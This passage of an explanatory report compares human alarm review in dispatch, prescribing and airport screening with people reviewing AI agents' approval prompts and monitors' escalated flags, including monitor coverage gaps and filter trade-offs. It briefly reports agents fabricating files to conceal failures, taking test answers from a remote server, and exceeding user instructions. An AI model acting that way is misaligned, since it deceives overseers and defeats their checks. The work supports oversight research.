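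The Copenhagen dispatchers lacked this immediate feedback. Managers can also use the records to measure missed threats directly, which they cannot do with override rates.

Reliable measurement takes many test images, though. If a screener catches 80% of threats, a 95% confidence interval based on 50 test images extends about 11 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to five points either way takes about 250 images. The images also have to vary in difficulty, because a gun seen from the side in a nearly empty bag is much easier to spot than one seen end-on among electronics.

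A high score can be misleading in two ways. Some inserted images look unrealistic, so screeners may learn to recognise the tests instead of the weapons. A screener who stopped every bag would also catch every inserted threat, so airports need to know how often each screener stops harmless bags too.

It is less clear how well the tests keep people alert. Even if one bag in 50 contained a test image, threats would still be as rare as the tools that people missed most often in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The European Union also limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time to keep their performance from declining. Yet the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Test images could help measure this.

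Inserting test cases is more dangerous in hospitals than in airports. An airport can reveal the test before anything happens to the passenger. A fictional alert about a real patient could lead a doctor to withhold a drug before learning that the alert was a test, so hospitals would need to use past or simulated cases, or intervene before the order took effect.

### How the redesigns compare

Most of this evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, which other events can easily distort. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies of prescribing alerts accounted for seasonal influences. Seasons matter for a condition such as sinusitis, which is more common in winter. The last column of the table therefore gives the explanation that best fits each result, though most of the results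 would fit more than one.

| Change | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcome | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking drug interaction alerts by severity | Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at a hospital without ranking | Not measured | Sensible discounting, but the hospitals may have differed |
| Removing intermediate drug interaction alerts | Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, with no clear improvement for other kinds | Not measured | Sensible discounting; counts against fatigue from total volume |
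| Interrupting doctors with advice on antibiotics | Best treatment rose from 7% to 30% of patients | Not established | Usefulness: doctors had many decisions to improve and could act at once |
| Nearly blocking a dangerous drug combination | Desired responses were 57.2%, compared with 13.5% under usual practice | Four delayed treatments; effect on bleeding unknown | Too much trust in own judgement for the rise in compliance; sensible discounting for the delays |
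| Making the safe choice the obvious one in a browser | Users heeded 58.3% of warnings, compared with 30.9% before | Unknown, because researchers could not identify real attacks | None of the four; people followed the default |
| Sending flags to remote nurses | No clear change in the care patients received | 16% lower risk of death, without full randomisation | Usefulness, though less fatigue or more credible advice could also explain it |
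| Inserting fictional threats into baggage images | Airports can measure how many threats screeners miss; effect on alertness unclear | Not established | Designed to counter the effect of rarity on attention, but not a test of it |

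## How people review AI agents' actions and monitors' flags today

Airports insert fake threats to find out how many real ones a screener would miss. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported a similar test of people supervising an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands and editing files.

People supervise agents in two ways. A user working with an agent answers approval prompts, which are requests to allow the agent's next action and appear whether or not anything looks wrong. A specialist at an AI company investigates escalated flags, which are cases a monitor has already marked as suspicious. Anthropic's test covered only approval prompts.

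An approval prompt gives the user almost no information about danger. If an agent asks before every command, its prompts, treated as flags, have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Their positive predictive value equals the base rate, so if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts need no objection. An escalated flag from a good monitor is far more likely to be true, and it reaches someone whose job at that moment is to investigate it. A result about approving prompts may therefore not hold for investigating escalated flags, or vice versa.

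### A dangerous command among the approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

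A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The researchers compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

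| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so blocking every command that either a tester or the classifier rejected would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

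The 800 commands that only the classifier blocked are correctable misses, and they make up 85% of the commands the classifier recognised as dangerous. The comparable figure in Copenhagen was 9.5%, so flags could have helped far more here. If the classifier had warned the testers instead, and they had heeded only a quarter of its warnings about these 800 commands, they would have caught another 200 dangerous commands, more than doubling their total. The experiment did not test this, because the classifier blocks commands itself rather than advising the user.

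### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' later rate was close to the 3% at which Claude Code's ordinary users reject prompts of any kind, as we would expect if the testers had stopped reading the prompts.

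The decline in the testers' rejection rate looks like alarm fatigue, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they let through, or 4%. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have rejected about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143.

Earlier work with similar tools may have already given the professional testers a habit of approving prompts, in which case their low catch rate at the start partly reflects fatigue from before the session. Anthropic also does not say how the researchers chose when to insert the dangerous command. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. Even so, shorter sessions would have left most of the problem in place, since fresh testers missed five dangerous commands out of six.

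### How far the result applies

There were enough testers that chance is not a serious concern, and the 95% confidence interval for the share they caught is about 12% to 16%. The testers' task and whom they were doing it for matter more than chance when interpreting the result.

The dangerous prompt looked like every other prompt and carried no warning, so the experiment measured how well people spot danger unaided. It can't show whether they would have ignored a correct flag. Presenting the prompt differently might have made a large difference. A new layout for Chrome's security warning, for instance, nearly doubled the share of users who heeded it.

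The testers were also not working on their own projects, so missing a danger would not have harmed them and they had little reason to interrupt the work. Laboratory studies of browser warnings overstated people's carelessness for much the same reason. But these testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

People working on their own projects also know what they asked the agent to do. This could matter a good deal, because it is the kind of information the classifier handles worst. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article by the company's engineers, describes a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might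 tell the agent to clean up a proposed change to some code, for example, and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the project. The classifier would have to guess whether "clean up" covered that, whereas the user would know. The testers were handling unfamiliar work, so the experiment may underestimate what people can add to the classifier in practice. (With only 52 actions, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

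Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The earlier article gives a separate figure for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' everyday use. If ten of the 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of those ten and 40 harmless actions, so five in six of its blocks would be needless.

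Most of these needless blocks don't require a person's attention. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, which takes one more attempt. The classifier can therefore work with a positive predictive value so low that people reviewing its flags would quickly lose patience. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Those prompts should be more likely than ordinary ones to concern something dangerous, and it would be useful to know whether people examine them more carefully.

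The experiment also appeared in an announcement promoting Anthropic's own product. An outside vendor ran the sessions, but the classifier's 89% overstates its performance if the dangerous commands came from the categories it was built to block. Its 83% on the 52 real actions suggests that any such bias was modest. The bias could explain several points of the 75-point gap between the classifier and the testers, but hardly all of it.

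Both articles advise users to keep reviewing the agent's actions when the stakes are high, such as changes to systems that customers depend on. The earlier one says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Very few people in the experiment seem to have checked carefully, which is a reason to doubt this advice, but the experiment doesn't show that careful review is useless. Someone who reviews three important changes in a day might do much better than someone who has to approve every routine command, though we can't tell from these figures how much better.

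### What users approve and reject in real work

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic. The figure in the earlier article was 93%, and the difference could reflect changes in the users, the prompts or the agent.

A high approval rate, like a high override rate, can result from correct decisions. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but considers the rate high enough to suggest that many users approve without reading. The experiment is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate.

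Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. One reason may be that plans are easier to judge than commands. A plan describes the work the user asked for, whereas a command may be a line of code whose effect takes some expertise to work out. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when they are still thinking about how to do it, and they see many fewer plans than commands.

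However, people have many more reasons to reject a plan than a command. The agent may have misunderstood the request or chosen an approach the user dislikes, and rejecting the plan is then a normal part of the conversation. The 39% shows that people will push back on a question they care about and feel able to answer, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan.

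Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people had left on. If they mostly used their rules to allow routine commands, the remaining prompts should have been more worth reading than average, which makes the high approval rate somewhat more worrying.

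Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison benefits from using people's own work, but users chose which mode to use. Someone who follows the company's advice would approve actions manually when working on important systems, where an agent can do serious harm. Manual sessions could then contain more harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier did. The percentages also cover only sessions that had already been flagged, so neither is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

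### How developers decide what to check

People do more to supervise agents than approve commands one at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits on the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent acts, and earlier research had mostly overlooked them.

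This helps explain why developers review plans and prompts differently. A developer who has restricted what the agent can access and challenged its plan may reasonably feel that most of the supervision is done by the time it asks to run a command. That division of effort would be sensible if the limits were tight, but many Claude Code users have rules that allow nearly any command.

The developers found it difficult to review an agent's code and relied on shortcuts. One was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Running automated tests, which check that software behaves as intended, takes much less effort than reading hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code. But Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which agents' code passed its tests and still didn't work properly.

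Tests are an even weaker check on how the agent behaved while it worked. An agent could delete the wrong files or copy private data to a public site, and the finished code might still pass every test. A developer who looks only at the results would have no reason to suspect anything.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for oversight that is efficient rather than perfect. Developers with deadlines can't check everything, and it can be rational to be selective. Those who spend their time on risky changes and skim the rest are following the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing. Interviews can't show whether developers choose the right changes to check, because interviews record how people describe their work, not which mistakes they let through.

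The sample was small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers chose frequent users of agents, and they expect less experienced people to find supervising agents harder.

### How an escalated flag reaches a person at OpenAI

OpenAI uses monitors to check what AI agents do inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next three are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. OpenAI says the aim is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

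The person who responds at the end of this process is much better placed than someone answering approval prompts. Automated systems have already done some of the investigating, much as Kaiser's remote nurses read a patient's record before anyone interrupted the ward staff. The responder is also not in the middle of another task that the agent is meant to help with.

But filtering can lose true cases. If each layer passes on only the cases it still considers suspicious, a true case has to get through all four to reach a person. If each layer correctly passed on 95% of the true cases it received, about 81% would reach a human (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Even an attentive responder could not act on the rest, because they would never see them.

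OpenAI gave figures for alert volume in March 2026, when the system was at an earlier stage. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the monitor had examined tens of millions of records of coding agents at work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which required human review. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour to test the system. No conversation reached the highest severity level, which LLMBase describes as meant for sophisticated misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The reviewers came from the Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams.

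That is six or seven alerts a day. Even if "tens of millions" meant only 20 million, the monitor sent people about one conversation in 20,000. A single intensive care patient can set off far more alarms in a day than these two teams received combined. Reviewers should have had time to look at every alert properly, so overload is unlikely to explain any true alerts they dismissed.

The figures also mean that the monitor rarely flagged harmless conversations. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, it would have wrongly flagged only about one harmless conversation in 20,000, a specificity of 99.995%. But most of the alerts could still be false. If one conversation in a million contained something serious, the 20 million conversations would include 20 serious cases, which could account for at most 2% of the 1,000 alerts.

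Red-team exercises make the reviewers' position harder to judge. An alert from an exercise may be correct about what the agent did and still need no emergency response. Reviewers who repeatedly find that a colleague caused an alert might start to assume the same about the next one.

OpenAI said in March that more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent can delete files or send data elsewhere in seconds. A review that starts half an hour later can stop the agent from continuing, help repair the damage or prevent a repeat, but it often can't prevent the first harmful action. Customers can now receive similar alerts, sometimes only after the action is complete. For them, the value of heeding an alert may depend mainly on whether they can still undo what the agent did.

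### Cases that never reach a reviewer

A small number of alerts is good news only if the monitor catches most of what matters. LLMBase reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that OpenAI's employees had reported through formal channels, along with others that nobody had reported. This is mildly reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the monitor catches misbehaviour that is hard to see.

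The monitor also didn't cover some activity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that this was less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI was working to include. For every 20 million conversations, 0.1% would be 20,000, which is 20 times the number of alerts that people reviewed. How much this gap matters depends on what the agents were doing there. A set-up built for an unusual experiment might well be riskier than an ordinary coding session.

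*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes two important gaps in what monitors cover. OpenAI's internal models caused an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitors missed it because they were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. At Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR found that internal monitoring left out activity outside Claude Code and missed the work of subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of a task. The quality of human review made no difference in either case, because the monitors raised no flags on this activity for people to review.

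Reviewers also can't easily discover these failures by themselves. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI shows people only the interactions that appear problematic, which it argues limits how much of its employees' activity other people read. This is a reasonable privacy protection, but it means that reviewers ordinarily see only flagged cases, and someone else has to look for misses among the millions of unflagged conversations. OpenAI's October account lists audits of current internal traffic as one of the ways it evaluates the system.

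### Whether reviewers wrongly dismiss true flags

No published study appears to measure how often specialist reviewers wrongly dismiss correct flags that were escalated to them. Anthropic's experiment doesn't, because its testers saw unmarked prompts. Alert counts don't either, because they cover every alert that reached reviewers, whatever the reviewers decided.

Tests of a monitor can easily leave out how human reviewers respond to its flags. Alongside its audits, OpenAI tests its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Such tests can show that the monitor raised a flag when it should have. Finding out whether the flag would have changed anything also requires recording what the human reviewer concluded, without telling the reviewer that the case is a test.

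Red-team exercises already provide suitable cases, because the people who run them know what the agent did. A few hundred cases would be enough for a useful estimate. If reviewers correctly upheld 90% of 200 flags on these cases, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four percentage points either way. As in airports, the cases would have to vary in difficulty. The company would also need to record how reviewers handle harmless cases.

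A second method is to have other experts re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags, as researchers have done with doctors' overrides. This uses real cases, but it needs a large sample if few of the dismissed flags were true. The experts might also share the reviewer's blind spots, especially if they work for the same company and see the same case summary.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators assess how much important agent activity a company monitors, and argues that effective monitoring should keep both misses and false alarms low. These evaluators could also compare reviewers' verdicts with what the agents actually did.

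OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployments among the ways the company measures how well its models behave. If human reviewers decide which alerts count as real misbehaviour, every true flag they wrongly dismiss also makes the model look safer than it is.

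## What the evidence predicts for human review of AI monitoring

No developer has published how often its reviewers dismiss true flags, so any prediction has to start from studies of people in other jobs. Ambulance dispatchers and doctors who prescribe drugs are the best studied, but their work differs from investigating an AI agent.

### How the three jobs compare

The last column describes specialists who receive escalated flags. Users who answer approval prompts are more like doctors interrupted while prescribing.

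| | Dispatchers in Copenhagen | Prescribers | Reviewers of escalated AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the problem is | About 1% of calls | Varies by drug and patient | Unknown, and probably very rare for serious cases |
| Share of flags that are true | 17.8% | 7.3% relevant in one sample from Seoul | Not published |
| Volume | Two or three a month each | Often hundreds or thousands a year each | Six or seven a day between two teams at OpenAI in March 2026 |
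| Time to respond | Seconds | Seconds, in the middle of another task | Minutes or longer, though the agent may already have acted |
| Checking a flag | One more question, which the caller may answer wrongly | Reading the record or asking the patient | Reading a long technical record of what the agent did |
| Feedback on dismissed flags | Almost none | Little | Clear if the flag came from a test, otherwise perhaps none |
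| Who pays for a false alarm | The ambulance service and other patients | The doctor, and a patient who loses a suitable drug | The reviewer, and a colleague whose agent has to stop |

People who review flags from AI monitoring have the advantage of few flags and enough time to check them. Investigating is their job at that moment, and they can read the record twice. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, since it usually takes some of the reviewer's time and perhaps interrupts a task. By the earlier cost rule, reviewers should be willing to check flags that have only a small chance of being true.

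Flags from AI monitors should also be more likely to reveal problems that people would otherwise miss and can still correct. The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised 90.5% of flagged cardiac arrests without seeing the alert, because they were already listening to the caller. Nobody reads the millions of agent records that a monitor leaves unflagged, so a true flag will often be the only sign that something went wrong.

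Human reviewers of AI agents are at a disadvantage because of the low base rate and the lack of independent information. Allegheny County's child welfare screeners caught many wrong scores because they could hear the caller and look up the original records. Someone reviewing an AI agent mostly has the same record the monitor read, parts of which may be misleading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

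It can also be unclear whether a flag is true. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and classify 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or too dangerous to allow. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 among the people who judged overridden medication alerts. A language model playing roles is weak evidence about human reviewers, and Turan chose difficult actions. Still, reviewers could plausibly disagree more often about whether an agent exceeded its instructions than pharmacists do about an allergy.

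Feedback is poor in all three jobs. It may be worst for AI reviewers, because a hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had a cardiac arrest, while sabotage that a reviewer dismissed might never be discovered. Developers can correct this more easily than hospitals can, because they can insert fictional agent records among the real ones without putting a patient at risk.

### Ten serious cases in ten million

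Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, each the full record of an agent's work on one task, and 10 of them contain something serious. A monitor flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless trajectories. Its specificity is 99.99%, but only 9 of its 1,009 flags (0.9%) are correct.

The company then adds a second automated stage that re-examines every flag. It keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 95% of the false ones, leaving an average of 8.1 true flags and 50 false ones. Now 13.9% of the flags that reach a person are true.

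A filter this good is realistic. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever that check flagged. According to Anthropic, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the careful check changed those figures to 0.4% and 17%. It therefore removed about 95% of the false flags and kept about 89% of the true ones. The 89% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, but in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the careful check kept 96% of the true flags.

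Whether the extra stage helps depends on how reviewers respond to it. The rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for reviewers of AI flags.

| Share of true flags that reviewers uphold | Serious cases caught without the second stage | Serious cases caught with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% without the second stage, 80% with it | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 70% without it, 88% with it | 6.3 | 7.1 |
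| 98% either way | 8.8 | 7.9 |

In the first row, the filter loses 0.9 true flags but improves reviewers' accuracy enough that they catch two more cases. The second row uses the detection rates of the radiologists who found 70% of cancers when 1% of mammograms showed cancer and 88% when half did. This overstates the filter's benefit, because the filter raises the share of true flags to only 13.9%, well short of half. The last row uses the accuracy of the students who could check each alarm in the simulated chemical plant, and in this case the filter makes the results worse.

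A filter that keeps 90% of true flags increases detection only if it raises the share of true flags that reviewers uphold by more than a ninth, for example from 63% to above 70%. If reviewers already uphold more than 90% of true flags, the filter lowers detection even if they uphold every true flag it keeps.

The filter also reduces review time. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing all 1,009 would take about 252 hours, or 28 hours per true flag. After the second stage, review would take less than 15 hours in total, or less than two hours per true flag.

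But discovering that an agent has sabotaged safety research or leaked confidential data is well worth 28 hours of work. If a check reliably gave the right answer, reviewers who properly weighed the time against the harm would check every flag, even at 0.9%. So sensible discounting can't easily justify the 50% in the first row. Reviewers might still fall that low because they had too little time, had stopped paying attention or were too sure of their first impression, or because the record did not settle the question.

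The example also assumes that serious cases are extremely rare, but some of what a monitor looks for is more common. Anthropic had a Claude model check about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing alignment research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%), including some where agents took the answers to a test from a remote server. On such work, over 99% of the flags from a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the example would be true, and a second stage would discard more true flags than false ones. A developer might therefore need different filters for different kinds of work.

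### A simulation of reviewers who tire

Turan also simulated what happens when a reviewer becomes less reliable with each escalation. The simulation used the same 125 actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to allow. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, let low-scoring actions run and escalated the rest to the reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

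reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches its minimum of 20% after 40 more reviews.

Turan varied the guard's threshold, which changed the share of actions it escalated, to see how many dangerous actions got through. A dangerous action got through if the guard let it run or the tired reviewer approved it.

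| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, whatever the reviewer's capacity, C. But this result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, as Turan says. If the reviewer never tired, escalating a dangerous action could only help and escalating a safe one would make no difference, so escalating everything would be safest. Under the formula, each review beyond C makes the reviewer less reliable on the next one, until reliability reaches its minimum. Escalating safe actions can therefore make the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one later.

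The last column of the table follows roughly from the formula alone. Someone with a capacity of 10 who reviews all 125 actions has an average reliability of 39%, so 61% of the dangerous actions would get through if they were spread evenly. With capacities of 25 and 50, 52% and 36% would get through. The simulated results are a little higher, presumably because the dangerous actions tended to come later in the list.

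So the simulation shows how harmful this kind of fatigue could be, but it isn't evidence that people tire this way. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so more of the dangerous actions would get through than in the simulation.

The best escalation rates don't carry over to company-wide monitoring either. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, so escalating two-thirds of them was not excessive. If one trajectory in a million is serious, escalating even 1% would send people 10,000 trajectories for every serious one.

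The formula also leaves out recovery. A team that receives six or seven flags a day would stay below even the lowest capacity in the table if a night's rest restores reviewers' attention. But if attention wears down over months, as learned neglect would suggest, the number of flags per day is a poor measure of fatigue. Turan proposes measuring the fatigue curve in real reviewers, and a long enough study could show which is true.

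### Improving the flags and leaving the decision to people

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to keep people in charge of agents' decisions and give those people much better support. They argue that nobody can list every way an agent might fail before its release, so someone has to judge its actions in context while it works. Current designs make this needlessly hard because users have to follow a fast stream of technical detail and answer repeated prompts while doing their own work.

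Mitchell and colleagues propose combining several remedies. Software could ask users for their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, or group related changes so users can judge them together. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.

The best argument for this approach is that people know things a classifier can only infer. Most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined concerned what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. Mitchell and colleagues add a longer-term reason. If developers train agents using approvals as a sign of success, careless approvals could teach the agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

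However, for people to match Anthropic's classifier, better support would have to make them reject more than six times as many dangerous commands as its testers did. A gain as large as the one from the nearly blocking drug alert would still leave people approving more than 40% of dangerous commands. Breaks would not close the gap, because fresh testers also did badly.

People may also reject the support. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too much on AI. Many Claude Code users already switch off all prompts, and prompts that require more thought could lead more people to do the same.

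Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. That is a good reason to doubt that adaptation will be quick or complete. But their claim that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires relies mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own reports. None of this evidence measures how well the same people detect mistakes over months of reviewing agents' work.

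### Blocking by default and reviewing afterwards

Anthropic's auto mode takes routine decisions away from the user. In the company article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) argues that human review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. People still see the results. For example, Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return finished code changes for review by morning.

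The case for blocking depends on needless blocks doing little harm. If 0.9% of flags are true, as in the trajectory example, automatically blocking every flagged action is worthwhile when a miss is worse than about 111 needless blocks. That many needless blocks would be hard to accept if each took up a person's time, but easy to accept if the agent just tries another method. Blocking also happens before the harm does, and Anthropic's classifier stayed equally effective in long sessions.

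People could then spend their time improving the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results over days or weeks and changes the system. Anthropic did something like systemic oversight with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

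The classifier would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. A person who reviews the finished code might not notice that the agent leaked a password along the way, and could not undo the leak. But the testers would have caught few of these commands either, so the misses are a better argument for restricting what agents can access than for bringing back the prompts.

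Reviewing finished work takes attention too. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. If the same number of people review them, each change gets about a fifth less time. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because customers chose whether to use it. Even so, blocking by default could leave people short of attention for reviewing finished work instead of individual commands.

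### Automated triage with a small specialist team

OpenAI's internal monitoring is the clearest example of automated triage, with four automated layers before any human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also lists isolated research environments and safeguards that block actions, so the company does not rely on triage alone.

This approach most closely matches what worked elsewhere. Kaiser's programme also sent flags to trained people who had time to investigate and colleagues who could act. A specialist team sees enough cases to gain experience, and its members don't need the agent to finish a task for them. The first two rows of the trajectory example show how filtering might also improve their judgement.

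Some cases never reach the team, and others reach it too late. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this monitoring "offline", meaning that people and monitors review actions after the agent has taken them.

The review team also has to keep up as agent use grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes the risk that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene. If agent use at OpenAI grew a hundredfold and the monitor flagged the same share of conversations, six or seven alerts a day would become about 650. At 15 minutes each, they would occupy about 20 full-time reviewers, each handling more than 30 a day. The company could afford to hire these reviewers, but the team would lose the low alert volume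 that is now one of its main advantages.

These approaches suit different kinds of harm, so a developer can use more than one. Blocking is the best protection against actions that do irreversible damage in seconds. The user can best clarify an ambiguous instruction, provided the questions they are asked are rare and clear. Specialists are more useful for misbehaviour that becomes visible only across many actions, such as an agent gradually weakening a safety experiment, where no single step looks dangerous enough to block.

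### Predictions that would separate the four explanations

Developers could test why reviewers dismiss true flags by inserting known cases into their normal work. The four explanations predict different results.

| If reviewers dismiss true flags mainly because... | Developers should find that... | It would count against this if... |
|---|---|---|
| they sensibly discount unreliable flags | they uphold more true cases in categories where more flags are true, and check nearly all flags when a check takes seconds | they ignored flags that they could check quickly and cheaply |
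| volume and repetition wear down their attention | they miss more equally difficult cases later in a shift or after busy weeks, and improve after rest | their performance stayed the same as the number of flags rose and the share that were true did not change |
| the flags give them nothing they can use | upholding more flags does not reduce harm, because the agent has already finished or someone already knew | harm fell when reviewers upheld more flags |
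| they trust their own judgement too much | they stick to a first opinion after seeing good evidence from the monitor, and are usually wrong when they do | they were usually right when they overrode the monitor |

At the volumes OpenAI reported in March, overload looks like the least likely reason for reviewers to fail to act on accurate alerts, but they may learn to discount alerts that resemble red-team exercises. A company could test this by comparing how thoroughly reviewers investigate similar cases in months with many exercises and months with few.

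The overconfidence prediction is the hardest to test. Reviewers would have to record an opinion on the trajectory before seeing the monitor's explanation, and that might make them more careful than usual. A developer could require this for a random sample of flags and compare the final verdicts on that sample with the verdicts on the other flags.

### Measurements developers could publish

GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge how well current monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish what share of their agents' work they monitor, what share of artificial attacks reach human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

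Multiplying the three shares gives the share of attacks that the whole system catches. If monitors cover 95% of agents' work, 80% of the attacks in that work reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the system catches 57% (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75). The separate figures show how much each step loses, and Coiera's rehabilitation study counted steps for the same reason. Here, a better monitor could help somewhat, but reviewers have the highest loss rate, missing 25% of the attacks that reach them.

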